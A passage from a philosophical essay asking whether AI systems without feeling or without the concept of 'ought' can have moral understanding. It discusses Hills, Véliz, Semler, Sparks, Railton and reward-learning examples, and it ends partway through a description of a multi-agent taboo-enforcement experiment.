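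Semler objects that most people would fail this test. People often rely on intuition and find their own moral judgements confusing, and even philosophers struggle to make their views coherent. She keeps Wallach and Vallor's point that understanding involves seeing how reasons and acts connect, and makes it more precise using the abilities Hills describes. Her objection succeeds if the test sets a minimum for moral understanding. The test may be about right as a description of what a very wise person has, but someone can fall well short of wisdom and still understand why taking the wallet is wrong.

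### Mara, Huck and a man with a rulebook

Otto owns a moral rulebook and follows it to the letter. One entry, which he knows by heart, reads "Taking a wallet is wrong, because its owner needs the money". The book has no entry for violins. The table compares Otto with Huck and with Mara, the member of Joyce's community who has no concept of wrongness.

| Ability | Mara | Huck | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
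| Follow the explanation | Sees why the owner would suffer, but not why taking the wallet is wrong | Yes | Only recognises the entry |
| Give it in one's own words | Can explain only why she leaves the wallet | Yes | Recites the entry |
| Get from the owner's need to "taking it is wrong" | Gets only to "he would be badly off" | Yes | Yes, from the entry |
| Do the same for the violin | Gets only to "she would be badly off" | Yes | No |
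| Get from "taking it is wrong" to the owner's need | Can't think the starting thought | Yes | Yes, from the entry |
| Do the same for the violin | Can't think the starting thought | Yes | No |

Huck understands ordinary theft, and on the raft he even worries that he is robbing Miss Watson, but his understanding fails when the victim is a slave. In the same chapter, Jim says that once he is free he will save up to buy his wife, and that if the owner of their two children won't sell them, he will get someone to steal them. Jim needs his children far more than most people need a wallet, yet Huck is shocked on behalf of the owner, a man he doesn't know. Hills's account can accommodate this because it applies to one wrong at a time, so Huck can understand why it is wrong to take a wallet without understanding why it is wrong to keep a man's children from him.

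Otto's two clear successes come from memory. If a printer's error had changed the entry to "because its owner needs the leather", he would repeat it with the same confidence. Adding an entry for violins would improve his score, but he would still fail on cases the book doesn't cover, such as a lost hearing aid. He also does badly on Sliwa's account, because he can't tell a good rulebook from a bad one. Sliwa considers a woman who has poor moral judgement but defers to reliable advisers, and argues that choosing a good adviser takes moral competence, because one must be able to recognise kindness and sincerity.

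Mara has none of the six abilities, so she does even worse than Otto, but the description of each ability uses the word "wrong". If we replace "taking it is wrong" with "taking it would hurt someone", she passes every part of the test. She can explain in her own words how a man without his rent money might lose his room, and she can work out without help what would happen to the busker. Otto would do no better on the new version. Mara's low score therefore comes entirely from her lack of the concept of wrongness, not from any difficulty in following reasons or applying them to new cases.

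### From "understanding why" to the concept

The third premise of the main argument was that moral understanding requires the concept of ought. Wrongness can stand in for ought here, since to think an act wrong is to think that one ought not to do it. Hills's account suggests a short argument for the premise:

1. Moral understanding is understanding why some act is right or wrong.
2. To understand why something is so, a person must believe that it is so.
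3. To believe that an act is right or wrong, a person must have the concept of rightness or wrongness.
4. So a person without these concepts has no moral understanding.

*The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) rejects step 1 but accepts step 2. Step 2 seems right, since someone who thinks Brazil won the 1986 football World Cup doesn't understand why Argentina won it. Step 3 also seems right, because Mara's habit of leaving wallets alone supports none of the inferences that come with believing it is wrong to take them.

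So the argument depends on step 1, which an example from chess seems to support. Someone who has never heard of the game can see where every piece stands. She sees the facts that make the position checkmate, but she doesn't understand why the game is over. Perhaps Mara likewise sees all the facts that make theft wrong without understanding what matters about them.

But some classifications matter less than the facts behind them. A man without the concept of a poison can't understand why chocolate is poisonous to dogs under that description, but he may know that it makes them dangerously ill, which is all he needs to understand to keep his dog safe. The dog's illness matters whether or not anyone classifies its causes. The wallet owner's need for his rent seems more like the illness than like the position of a bishop, which matters only because of the rules of chess. A promise is more like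 the bishop's position, since it depends on an idea of what people owe. Step 1 is therefore more plausible for broken promises than for cruelty.

### Understanding what matters

Dishaw gives two arguments against step 1. In the first, a hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise the price until many patients can't afford it. He knows this would be wrong, and can explain that he could never justify it to the people who need the medicine. He can judge similar cases just as well, so he seems to have all six of Hills's abilities. But he doesn't see why the plan's wrongness should count against carrying it out. Dishaw thinks the manager lacks an important part of moral understanding, not just good motives. A weak-willed manager would conclude that he shouldn't raise the price and then raise it anyway, but this manager never reaches that conclusion.

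A defender of step 1 could reply that the manager doesn't really understand why the plan is wrong, because he doesn't know what wrongness is. Dishaw compares him with Noor, who thinks that "bachelor" also covers married men who haven't spoken to their wives for a month. Noor can still understand why her bad-tempered, selfish brother is a bachelor, because her mistake has nothing to do with why he is unmarried. The comparison is not quite fair, since Noor is wrong only about some unusual cases, whereas the manager doesn't understand the point of calling anything wrong. Still, the manager can say more about why the plan is wrong than most people could, and it would be strange to deny that he understands any of it.

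Dishaw's case from the other direction adapts a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. During the German occupation of France, a student whom Dishaw calls Pierre must choose between joining the Resistance and staying with his grieving mother. Suppose he ought to stay but decides that he ought to join. He can't understand why he ought to stay, because he doesn't believe that he ought to, and he can't understand why he ought to join, because it isn't true that he ought to. If he has no other moral beliefs about his situation, step 1 implies that he has no moral understanding of it at all. Dishaw finds this too harsh, because Pierre sees that his mother's loneliness counts in favour of staying and that his companions' sacrifices count in favour of joining, and he goes wrong only in weighing these considerations against each other.

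Dishaw concludes that moral understanding can also be a grasp of how a consideration bears on what to do. To have this grasp, a person must be aware of a true consideration, think of it as important, and be disposed to use it correctly when she deliberates. She doesn't need to explain why it is a reason. For example, someone who remembers that she promised to help a friend move house can act on that promise without a theory of why promises should be kept.

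Pierre has the concept of ought, so his case does not show that Mara has moral understanding. But Dishaw's conditions don't mention the concept, and he does not regard the general question of what to do as a moral one, since it also comes up when people choose a restaurant. Mara asks it all the time, for example when she decides to lend the carpenter her saw instead of using it herself.

The doubtful condition is the one about importance. If Mara thought that the carpenter's need should count even with a neighbour who didn't care about him, she would be close to having the idea of an ought. If she only noticed that she cared about it herself, she would understand something about her own tastes. But she can also grasp that having a saw is important to the carpenter, which is true whatever she or anyone else wants. A con man can grasp the same thing about his victim's savings, but he uses the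 knowledge differently, and Dishaw's condition about using considerations correctly would exclude him. So there is a good case that Mara understands how the carpenter's need bears on what to do.

Someone who accepts this case still has to explain how Mara deals with conflicts between reasons. Sliwa describes Samir, who has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend. He sees that honesty, his friend's welfare and the risk to their friendship all count, but he can't weigh them until someone whose judgement he trusts tells him that the reasons for honesty are stronger. Mara has a similar problem when two neighbours need her saw on the same day. She can ask which of them would suffer more without it. But if she has promised it to the one who would suffer less, or likes him better, the only further question she can ask is what she wants most. Either she can in some sense weigh the considerations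 correctly without the idea that one ought to take priority, or her understanding is limited to single considerations and doesn't extend to conflicts between them.

Blame raises a different problem. Mara understands that the man who took the carpenter's saw cared more about the saw than about the carpenter, so she can distinguish him from a flood that might have carried it away. But she can't see that the carpenter has a complaint against the thief that he could not have against a flood. One could reply that understanding what is bad about theft is separate from blaming people. That is a reasonable position, but most people would say that anyone who understands why stealing is wrong understands why the victim may object to it.

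Mara also has trouble recognising her own mistakes. If she refuses to lend a neighbour her saw and then learns that he needed it to mend the roof over a sick child, she will wish she had lent it, because she has learned a new fact. But suppose she knew about the child and didn't feel much for him that day, then felt a great deal for him a week later. In her place, Ben would say he had been wrong to care so little, whereas Mara can say only that she has changed. She might want to be someone who is always moved by a sick child, and she could judge herself by that wish. But if she lost it, she would have no grounds for thinking she had become worse.

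### Understanding as a skill

Another way to resist the third premise is to say that moral understanding is a skill, and that a skilled person need not classify what she responds to. Sliwa describes perfect pitch as the ability to identify which note is playing. Imagine a singer who can sing back any note exactly but has never learned that notes have names. She can't identify a note as C, so by this description she lacks perfect pitch, but nobody would say that she can't hear the note. Mara might hear suffering and need in the same way. (Not everyone who doubts Hills's list would accept this. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, discusses problem cases for her abilities, but takes moral grasp to be a kind of knowledge, grounded in what Belkoniene calls moral appreciation.)

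A skill must be something a person can do well or badly, and someone who has it can usually notice when she slips. The singer can hear that she is flat. Mara can often check her own performance too. If she puts a blanket round a cold child and he goes on shivering, she fetches another. But if her mistake causes no distress, as when she keeps a saw that its owner has forgotten, she sees no sign of it. She may also settle most conflicts well by feel, as Julie does. But Julie can come to see that she got one wrong, whereas if Mara gets one wrong and everyone is content, only an observer who has the concept of wrongness can tell.

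The third premise is therefore true if moral understanding means understanding why acts are wrong, since that requires believing that they are wrong. It is probably false if moral understanding can also mean knowing what is at stake for other people and using that knowledge well. An agent could have much of the second kind of understanding and none of the first. If Mara had walked behind Orwell's prisoner, she could have noticed him step around the puddle, and realised that in two minutes there would be one mind less in the world, without being able to think that the hanging was wrong.

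## Whether moral understanding requires feeling

When Mara sees that the carpenter can't work without his saw, she feels for him, and that feeling may be part of how she understands his situation. Suppose, by contrast, that the station replaces its cleaning robot with one that reasons with "wrong" as well as Ben does and can explain why the owner of a lost wallet needs it, but feels nothing. Many philosophers would say that the new robot still understands nothing about morality.

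People who say that an AI system lacks feeling do not all mean that it lacks the same thing. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences of any kind, even just seeing a square. Sentience, as the word is used here, is the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Moral emotions such as guilt and compassion are more specific still, since a crab might feel pain but not guilt. So if someone manages without guilt, we cannot infer whether she could manage without pain.

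### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and cry at sad films, and it could also betray its friends. She concludes that it could not be one, and that algorithms can't either. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

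1. An agent acts for a moral reason only if it understands the moral significance of something, so that the thing matters to it.
2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
3. An agent that feels nothing can't value anything, so nothing matters to it.
4. So an agent that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons.

Suppose a woman tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and that this hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. Véliz doesn't require someone to have had the same experience as the other person. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only if they have felt some kind of pain. For a machine that feels nothing, what we call values would be only a list of weighted items.

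Some of Véliz's other examples are less useful for this argument. She says that a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, that an algorithm that advertises worthless college courses to poor people can't wonder whether it should, and that a killer robot can't become a pacifist. But these machines lack the ability to question their goals. If engineers gave the killer robot the capacity to feel pain and changed nothing else, it still couldn't become a pacifist. A zombie could, because it does whatever a person would do. The zombie is therefore the example that tests whether feeling is necessary. Véliz says only that it is questionable whether a zombie responds to reasons, then concludes that the idea of a zombie moral agent is incoherent.

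She also argues that an unfeeling machine would follow substitutes for what matters. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, but a nurse is right to vaccinate a child who will cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations but will miss others. This is a real danger, but feeling doesn't remove it, because Viktor, who can't bear the sound of screaming, feels a great deal and also follows a substitute.

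Her most practical worry is that blaming an algorithm may let its designers escape responsibility. That is a good reason to keep holding designers responsible, but not evidence about what the algorithm understands.

### Whether the concept of wrongness needs emotion

Semler discusses a 2016 argument by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno that emotion is part of the concept of wrongness. Rodogno holds that a person can use "morally wrong" correctly only if she has fully grasped when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares "wrong" with "red" by imagining a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can report that a tomato is red and infer that it isn't green. But colours are also connected with moods such as calm and tiredness, and Rodogno thinks she can't grasp these connections because they depend on what the colours look like. In his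 view, someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of the meaning of "wrong".

Semler replies that this standard for having a concept is too strict. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume that she already has the concept of red. Semler adds that the blind woman could learn that blue calms people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood.

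The first reply is convincing. The second is weaker, since the blind woman would have to ask sighted people whether her guess about red was right. But wrongness may be easier to grasp without feeling than the look of a colour is without sight. Whether the carpenter has reason to resent the man who took his saw depends on whether the man meant to take it and whether the carpenter had lent it to him, and the new robot could find out both. Rodogno's view also faces Nichols's objection to Gibbard, that children seem to judge acts wrong well before they understand guilt.

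Semler thinks that other moral concepts need experience even less. Someone can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, and can know what a promise is without having been let down. Pain is a harder case because the feeling is so central to it. She distinguishes the first-personal concept of pain, which includes what pain feels like, from the third-personal concept people use to think about someone else's pain. An agent with only the third-personal concept would know that people want their pain to stop and that pain affects what they do. Semler thinks it would also know that causing pain is bad, and that this is enough for it to know its obligations.

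### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons that were meant to hold however good the technology became. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the first in three steps:

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
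2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

They do not say what moral judgement needs instead of a code, but their candidates include consciousness and practical wisdom. Philosophical Disquisitions objects to the first step because machine learning lets a system draw its own principles from a large number of examples. Language models have strengthened that objection. Semler makes the related point that if the problem is codifiability, it concerns how people program machines, not whether machines are conscious.

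The second objection is that even a weapon that chose its targets well would not be acting for the right reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that picks the wrong one 5% of the time but can't use moral reasons. Purves and his colleagues compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who doesn't treat the harm he does as a reason against doing it. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even if he killed only legitimate targets. But Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection.

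*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal either. It argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This may be a good argument for deploying the weapon instead of the troops, but it does not claim that the weapon acts for any reason.

Semler argues that a machine without feelings could act for moral reasons, and divides this capacity into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. To act for moral reasons, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. None of these obviously requires a feeling, since people can learn of injuries from written reports and sometimes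 weigh reasons coolly.

Véliz holds that an agent must also feel the pull of a reason. Semler answers that if we discovered that feelings hadn't influenced someone's careful moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also make people worse at responding to reasons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

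Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. Semler can agree, because she thinks an unfeeling agent could also have desires. On the theory she favours, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. Thea, for instance, can want a marker to write on the whiteboard and feel nothing in particular. Likewise, Semler says, a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off.

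Thea's case shows that a person can have a desire she doesn't feel. It doesn't show that something that has never felt anything could have desires, and Véliz would say that Thea wants the marker only because other things matter to her in a way she does feel. But Véliz needs more than the observation that human desires usually come with feelings. If a zombie gave up its holiday to nurse a sick neighbour, and would have done so even if no one found out, it would be odd to say that it didn't want her to recover. Someone could insist that the zombie only had something that produced the same sacrifices as wanting, but that disagreement would be about what a desire is and would have little to do with morality.

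### Understanding why pain is bad

Semler's argument about understanding begins with Hills's list of six abilities, which does not mention feeling. Sliwa gives feelings a larger role but allows other ways to gain moral understanding, so Semler infers that a lack of feeling need not rule it out.

She then argues that people can understand experiences they have never had. A person who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that someone else is one. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. Mel, who has sometimes been sad, would be wrong to think she knows from her sadness what it is like to be depressed.

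These examples are not enough to establish Semler's claim, because everyone in them has felt something. Mel's case shows that a little experience may not be enough for understanding, but some experience could still be necessary. Semler acknowledges this problem and calls her claim partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She says defenders of the requirement must still explain why some minimal experience of pain would make the difference.

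They could begin with what Ben would say if asked why it is wrong to break a person's arm. He would soon answer that it hurts. If then asked what was so bad about hurting, he would have little to add, but he has been hurt and remembers it. The new robot could give the same answers, but it would have only other people's word that pain is bad. In this respect it would be like Eleanor, who believed that eating meat was wrong because her friend told her so.

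The comparison with Eleanor is good but limited, because she was lost when a new case came up, whereas the robot might do very well. It could notice that a silent patient was in pain and predict which of two injuries he would dread more. It would still not know what pain is like, and if that is what makes pain bad, it would be missing part of the reason not to cause it. But not every wrong depends on pain. If Ben promises a dying friend to publish her poems and then burns them after her death, she never suffers from it. The robot could understand why she had a claim on him without knowing what a broken arm feels like.

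### People with the words but not the aversion

Joyce's villagers are averse to harming others but make no moral judgements. Psychopaths may be the reverse, since they speak the language of right and wrong but show little guilt or compassion. Véliz says they can report what other people think is wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. If a person needs moral emotions to grasp the concept of wrongness, psychopaths should make mistakes when they use it.

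In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure British hospitals the moral/conventional test, which examines whether people distinguish harming someone from breaking a convention. He thought people learn that harm is wrong through their distress at a victim's distress, so he expected the psychopaths to treat harm as a mere breach of convention. He reported that the other offenders distinguished the two kinds of act but the psychopaths did not. Contrary to his prediction, the psychopaths treated conventions like moral rules, tending to say that breaking them would be wrong even if there were no rule against it. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

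Blair suggested that the psychopaths might have been trying to show that they had reformed. A patient who hopes to leave a secure hospital has good reason to condemn everything on the list, including talking in class, whatever he really thinks.

In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners that half the acts on a list were wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones they were, so a prisoner could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners did, but some of its components did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

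Their study is the better evidence on whether psychopaths can tell the two kinds of act apart, because it was much larger and its design made strategic answers less useful. But a prisoner could do well on it by predicting what most people would say, so it can't show whether he has any conviction of his own. It also doesn't explain why Blair's psychopaths said so little about victims, which may be a better sign of their understanding than how they sorted the acts.

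Neither study can show whether a being with no feelings at all could understand morality, because psychopaths feel pleasure, anger and pain. Véliz makes this point in her own defence, since she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. She also cites evidence that more callous people tend to tolerate more pain, though this doesn't show that one causes the other. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand what is wrong and do it anyway. She adds that if they do understand less than other people, the cause may be their poor reasoning and self-control.

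According to Semler, Jeanette Kennett held that moral agency doesn't need empathy, because autistic people lack it and still make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. She argued that affective empathy is the kind that matters, because psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people are the other way round. Both arguments generalise broadly about groups whose members differ a great deal. Even if Aaltola's generalisations hold, psychopaths might behave badly for one of the reasons that Semler gives.

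### What the concept of ought would still do

If Véliz is right, the old cleaning robot lacks moral understanding because it feels nothing. The new robot has the concept of "ought" but also feels nothing, so it would understand no more than the old one. The main argument's conclusion would then be true of unfeeling systems, but not because they lack the concept. Its third premise, that moral understanding requires the concept, would still matter for Mara, who has feelings, and for any machine that turned out to have them.

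If Semler is right, an AI's lack of feeling does not rule out moral understanding, which depends instead on concepts that represent norms. The test would then be whether the system can represent a standard, apply it to a new case and find fault with its own conduct.

The answer may also depend on the kind of wrong. Feeling is most plausibly necessary for understanding cruelty, and that is also where Mara seems to manage best without the concept of "ought". The concept matters most for promises and debts, where feeling seems to matter least. The new robot could work out that Mara should return the forgotten saw, which Mara could not do, but she would understand much better than the robot why people don't want to be cut.

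## Whether a value system learned from reward can contain an ought

The new station robot has the concept of "wrong" only because the example gives it one, while the old robot has only what it learned from points and penalties. The main argument depends on there being systems that behave well but lack the concept of "ought". If learning from points and penalties could never produce an ought, every well-behaved system that learned only in this way would be such a system.

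In 2006 the philosopher James Moor published *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, which sorts machines by how ethics enters into their workings. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers built it that way. A cash machine pays out the right amount and an autopilot keeps passengers safe, though nothing in either machine stands for honesty or safety. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical categories and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents positions and legal moves. (Moor also described full ethical agents, such as human adults, who have consciousness and free will as well.)

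The old robot looks like an implicit agent, but Moor's distinction is easiest to apply when a programmer has written down the machine's categories. The robot's categories came from training, so an observer has to find out what they are. Even an explicit agent may lack the concept of "ought". A machine could store the label "forbidden" beside certain acts and use it much as Otto uses his rulebook.

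### The price of a flowerbed

Imagine an agent that has learned to take whichever route to a gate brings the highest total reward. Reaching the gate earns 10 points, each step costs 1, and crossing the neighbour's flowerbed costs 20. (Standing still also costs 1 per step, so the agent can't save points by staying where it is.) The route across the bed takes 4 steps and the route around it takes 8:

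- Across the bed: 10 − 4 − 20 = −14
- Around the bed: 10 − 8 = 2

The agent goes around, and an onlooker might think it respects the neighbour's flowers. Then the council closes a footpath, and the detour grows to 30 steps. Going around is now worth 10 − 30 = −20, which is less than the −14 for crossing the bed, so the agent walks across it. A detour of *n* steps is worth 10 − *n*, which is more than −14 only while *n* is less than 24, so the flowers are worth 20 extra steps to the agent.

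Someone who accepts a prohibition may, like the agent, be willing to cross. Ben would cross a flowerbed to reach a child who had fallen into a pond, but he would think he owed the neighbour an explanation, and perhaps some new plants. Once the agent has lost its 20 points, it has nothing further to make up for. For the agent, the penalty works like a toll, which a driver can pay without having done anything wrong.

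If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the agent takes any detour of fewer than 1,004 steps. If the penalty is infinite, it takes the detour however long it is. It now behaves like someone who thinks nobody may ever step on a flowerbed, but only the size of the penalty has changed. Its designers could have produced the same behaviour by fencing off the bed or by deleting "step onto the bed" from the available moves, and a fence doesn't give anyone the idea of a prohibition. The agent still has no view about the neighbour's children running across the flowers, and it can't think that it crossed the bed when it ought not to have.

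An infinite penalty also gives bad guidance where a prohibition would give good guidance. Suppose every route crosses flowers, but one crosses a single bed and another crosses ten. Both are worth minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer the less destructive one. A narrow path with a one-in-a-million chance of stepping into the flowers is also worth minus infinity, which makes it no better than walking straight through them.

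A patch of nettles that stings the agent could also carry a penalty of 20. The agent would avoid nettles and flowers in the same way, because both count as −20 in its calculations. Ben avoids both too, but in thick boots he will walk through the nettles and still go around the flowers. The designers could write a reward that drops the nettle penalty whenever the agent wears boots. The agent would then behave as Ben does, but the reason for treating the two patches differently would be the designers' rather than its own.

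### Reflective distance

Sparks thinks such agents lack "reflective distance", the ability to step back from one's own motivations and ask whether to act on them. He thinks moral judgement requires this ability, and Korsgaard thinks moral agents need much the same one.

Sparks starts from the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal can be represented as an attempt to maximise some suitable reward. Doing what is right seems to be a goal, so if the hypothesis is true, some learning agent should succeed in making moral judgements. He then examines the components of reinforcement learning to find which of them could contain such a judgement.

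The first candidate is the reward function, which resembles a moral standard because the agent doesn't choose it and it shapes what the agent does. But an agent with a fixed reward function can't ask whether that reward is worth pursuing. Sparks also points out that "right" always means more than whatever makes an act right. Keeping a promise may make an act right, but "right" doesn't mean "keeps a promise", since it is sometimes right to break one. Reward has no such extra meaning, so the agent at the flowerbed can't ask whether crossing really deserved −20.

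The value function looks more promising, because a prediction of reward that guides action, like a moral judgement, seems to be partly like a belief and partly like a desire. But the figure of −14 only predicts the reward the route will bring, and comparing it with other predictions does not let the agent examine its motives and reject some of them. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) makes the related point that a simple ranking of options by preference has difficulty representing the conflict in a drug addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it.

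The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences rather than pursue a fixed objective. They are uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them by watching people. At the flowerbed, such a machine might assign a 70% probability to the neighbour minding about her flowers. It would watch her for clues, and meanwhile count crossing as a loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14 points.

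Sparks replies that this uncertainty is about the wrong question. With enough observation, the machine may become certain of what people want, but it should still be able to ask whether giving it to them is right. Suppose a whole village wants a newcomer's garden trampled, and the newcomer has come to believe he deserves no better. A machine of Russell's kind could learn all this and have nothing left to ask. Making the uncertainty permanent would not obviously help, since the machine would weigh a penalty of 14 against other rewards just as it would a penalty of 20. Sparks suspects that moral thought involves a deeper uncertainty, which a list of probabilities can't express, but he doesn't know what it would be. He sees no reason to think a machine could never have it.

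He also thinks that reinforcement learning describes actions too simply. A chess move could be a blunder, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent, depending on what the player has in mind. Most learning agents represent only the move. An agent that can't tell trampling flowers out of spite from trampling them in a hurry can't judge whether the spite was wrong.

Reflective distance may be more than the concept of "ought" requires. A four-year-old who insists that nobody may push probably doesn't step back and examine her motives, yet she has some idea of a prohibition. The agent at the flowerbed doesn't meet even this lower standard. A more serious problem is that Sparks examines only the reward function and the value function, and a trained system may contain much else. Children also learn partly from rewards and punishments, and they come to make moral judgements even though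 no treat or scolding is itself one. Whether a system has an ought depends on what training has produced inside it, which can't be determined from the reward alone.

### Values attached to acts

Learning can attach a value directly to an act. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, distinguishes this from a value that depends on outcomes. In "model-free" learning, the learner stores a single value for an act in a given situation, summarizing how well that act has gone before. In "model-based" learning, the learner builds a model of what leads to what and works out an act's value from the outcomes it expects. A person can do both at once. Railton describes going down to his cellar to replace a dead light bulb and still flipping the switch at the top of the stairs. He knows the switch will do nothing, but flipping it has always worked before.

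In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman used this distinction to explain a well-known puzzle. Most people say one should divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. On Cushman's account, as Railton reports it, people have learned from long experience that violent shoving turns out badly, while few have any such experience with railway levers. People therefore attach a strongly negative value to shoving, and the thought that this shove would save five lives does not change that value.

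A negative value stored for an action looks more like a prohibition than anything else in reinforcement learning does. It counts against the act itself, whatever good might come of it. For example, an agent with a negative stored value for stepping in a neighbour's flowerbed would keep walking around that spot even after she concreted it over, until new experience changed the value.

But an experiment by Cushman and his colleagues in 2012 suggests that such values are only inhibitions. People were reluctant to hammer on a trouser leg that they knew contained a plastic pipe, and to pull the trigger of a heavy fake gun pointed at the experimenter's face. Presumably few of them thought it was wrong to hit a pipe. If so, they had an aversion to the act without a prohibition against it, like Joyce's villagers, even though they certainly had the concept of "ought".

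Railton doubts that stored values can fully explain the puzzle. Someone whose cellar light stayed broken for weeks would eventually stop flipping the switch, but philosophers who have thought about the footbridge for years still feel that pushing is worse. In an informal classroom poll, Railton also gave 42 students a case in which the only way to save five bus passengers is to shove a large man onto a suicide bomber as the doors close, and 70% said they should push him. The bus differs from the footbridge in many ways, but the result suggests that people aren't reacting only to the shove. Railton thinks they are drawing on a much richer model of the people involved and their intentions.

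### Values that are not centred on the agent

Learning may also produce something like concepts. Sotala suggests that a learner will group situations that are similar in reward, and that human values are concepts of this kind, which people come to value for their own sake. He cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In its internal representation of *Space Invaders*, some screens that looked quite different but were worth about the same lay close together.

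This grouping could give the agent at the flowerbed a concept that covers flowerbeds, vegetable plots and newly sown lawns. But the concept would also cover the nettles, because they carry the same penalty. To separate the nettles from the rest, the agent would have to represent something besides its own gains and losses.

Railton argues that learning can supply this. A rat in a maze learns which way to turn from where it stands, but its brain also forms a map of the maze that does not depend on the rat's position. While the rat rests, activity in this map traces shortcuts the rat has never taken. Railton thinks people form similar maps of value, not centred on themselves. An infant depends on other people and needs to predict them, which is easier if she represents what is good or bad for them as well as for her. Young babies who see someone in distress mainly become upset themselves, but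 at about nine or ten months they begin to show concern for that person. From about the age of six, some children whose families eat meat become vegetarians and give animal suffering as their reason.

Railton explains what would make such learning moral by listing six features that competing moral theories share. Moral evaluation is impartial, general and consistent. It doesn't depend on any authority, it treats harm and benefit to others as important in themselves, and it guides thought and action. He argues that ordinary learning processes can produce evaluations with these features without an inborn moral faculty. He also takes the success of artificial neural networks as a sign of how much general-purpose learning can do, so his argument doesn't obviously apply only to brains.

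An agent that learned a map of this sort could represent the nettles as bad for whoever walks through them and the trampling as bad for the neighbour. It would then work out that boots solve only the first problem. Representing the two harms separately is a real advance on combining them into a single value, and it would give the agent much of what Mara has, since she knows what is at stake for other people.

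It wouldn't follow that the agent had the concept of "ought". Suppose it adds up the harms and benefits to everyone, gives its own no special weight, and does whatever produces the best total. It seems to have all six of Railton's features. Yet it might have no idea that anybody is required to do anything, and might see someone who tramples a garden for fun only as lowering the total. It would in effect be like Mara, except that its sympathy would extend equally to everybody.

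Railton could reply that real children go further than this. The preschoolers who pass Turiel's test also resist hurting someone when an adult announces a new rule requiring it. He argues plausibly that few parents deliberately reward a child for distinguishing what morality requires from what adults require. But parents do say "you mustn't" many times a day. The children show that a learner can arrive at an ought, but they don't show whether it could do so if nobody ever told anyone what they must not do.

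The philosopher Julia Haas, who works at DeepMind, has proposed using reinforcement learning to model moral thought. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing* moral AI, she believes that the usual division of the mind into reasoning and feeling leaves out a third function, which is valuing. Valuing influences even where people's eyes rest, and people can value abstract things such as justice as well as food. If morality depends on this function, then a theory of how learners come to value things might explain a good deal of it. Haas set out her proposal in a 2020 paper called *Moral gridworlds*. (A gridworld is a small simulated world of squares in which researchers test learning agents. The flowerbed would fit in one.)

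Haas's approach could explain how an agent that can represent justice comes to care about it, but an agent can't attach a value to an idea it doesn't have. Similarly, a system that already represented some acts as forbidden could learn to give forbidden acts a low value, which would move it to comply. It would have to get the idea that those acts were forbidden from some other part of its learning, perhaps from watching how others behave.

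### Agents that learned to enforce a taboo

People usually learn prohibitions from one another, but the agent at the flowerbed has never met anyone. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put groups of eight learning agents into a simulated world full of berries. The agents began with no knowledge of the game and no representation of "norm" or "punishment". They saw only coloured pixels around them and could move, turn, or fire a beam at another agent.

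Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent began to get less reward from every berry it ate. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which berry had caused this. In some versions of the world, pink berries were also taboo, and eating one gave the agent a coloured mark that only other agents could see. The mark stayed until another agent hit the marked agent with the beam.

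| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a berry when healthy | +4 |
| Eating a berry when poisoned | +1 |
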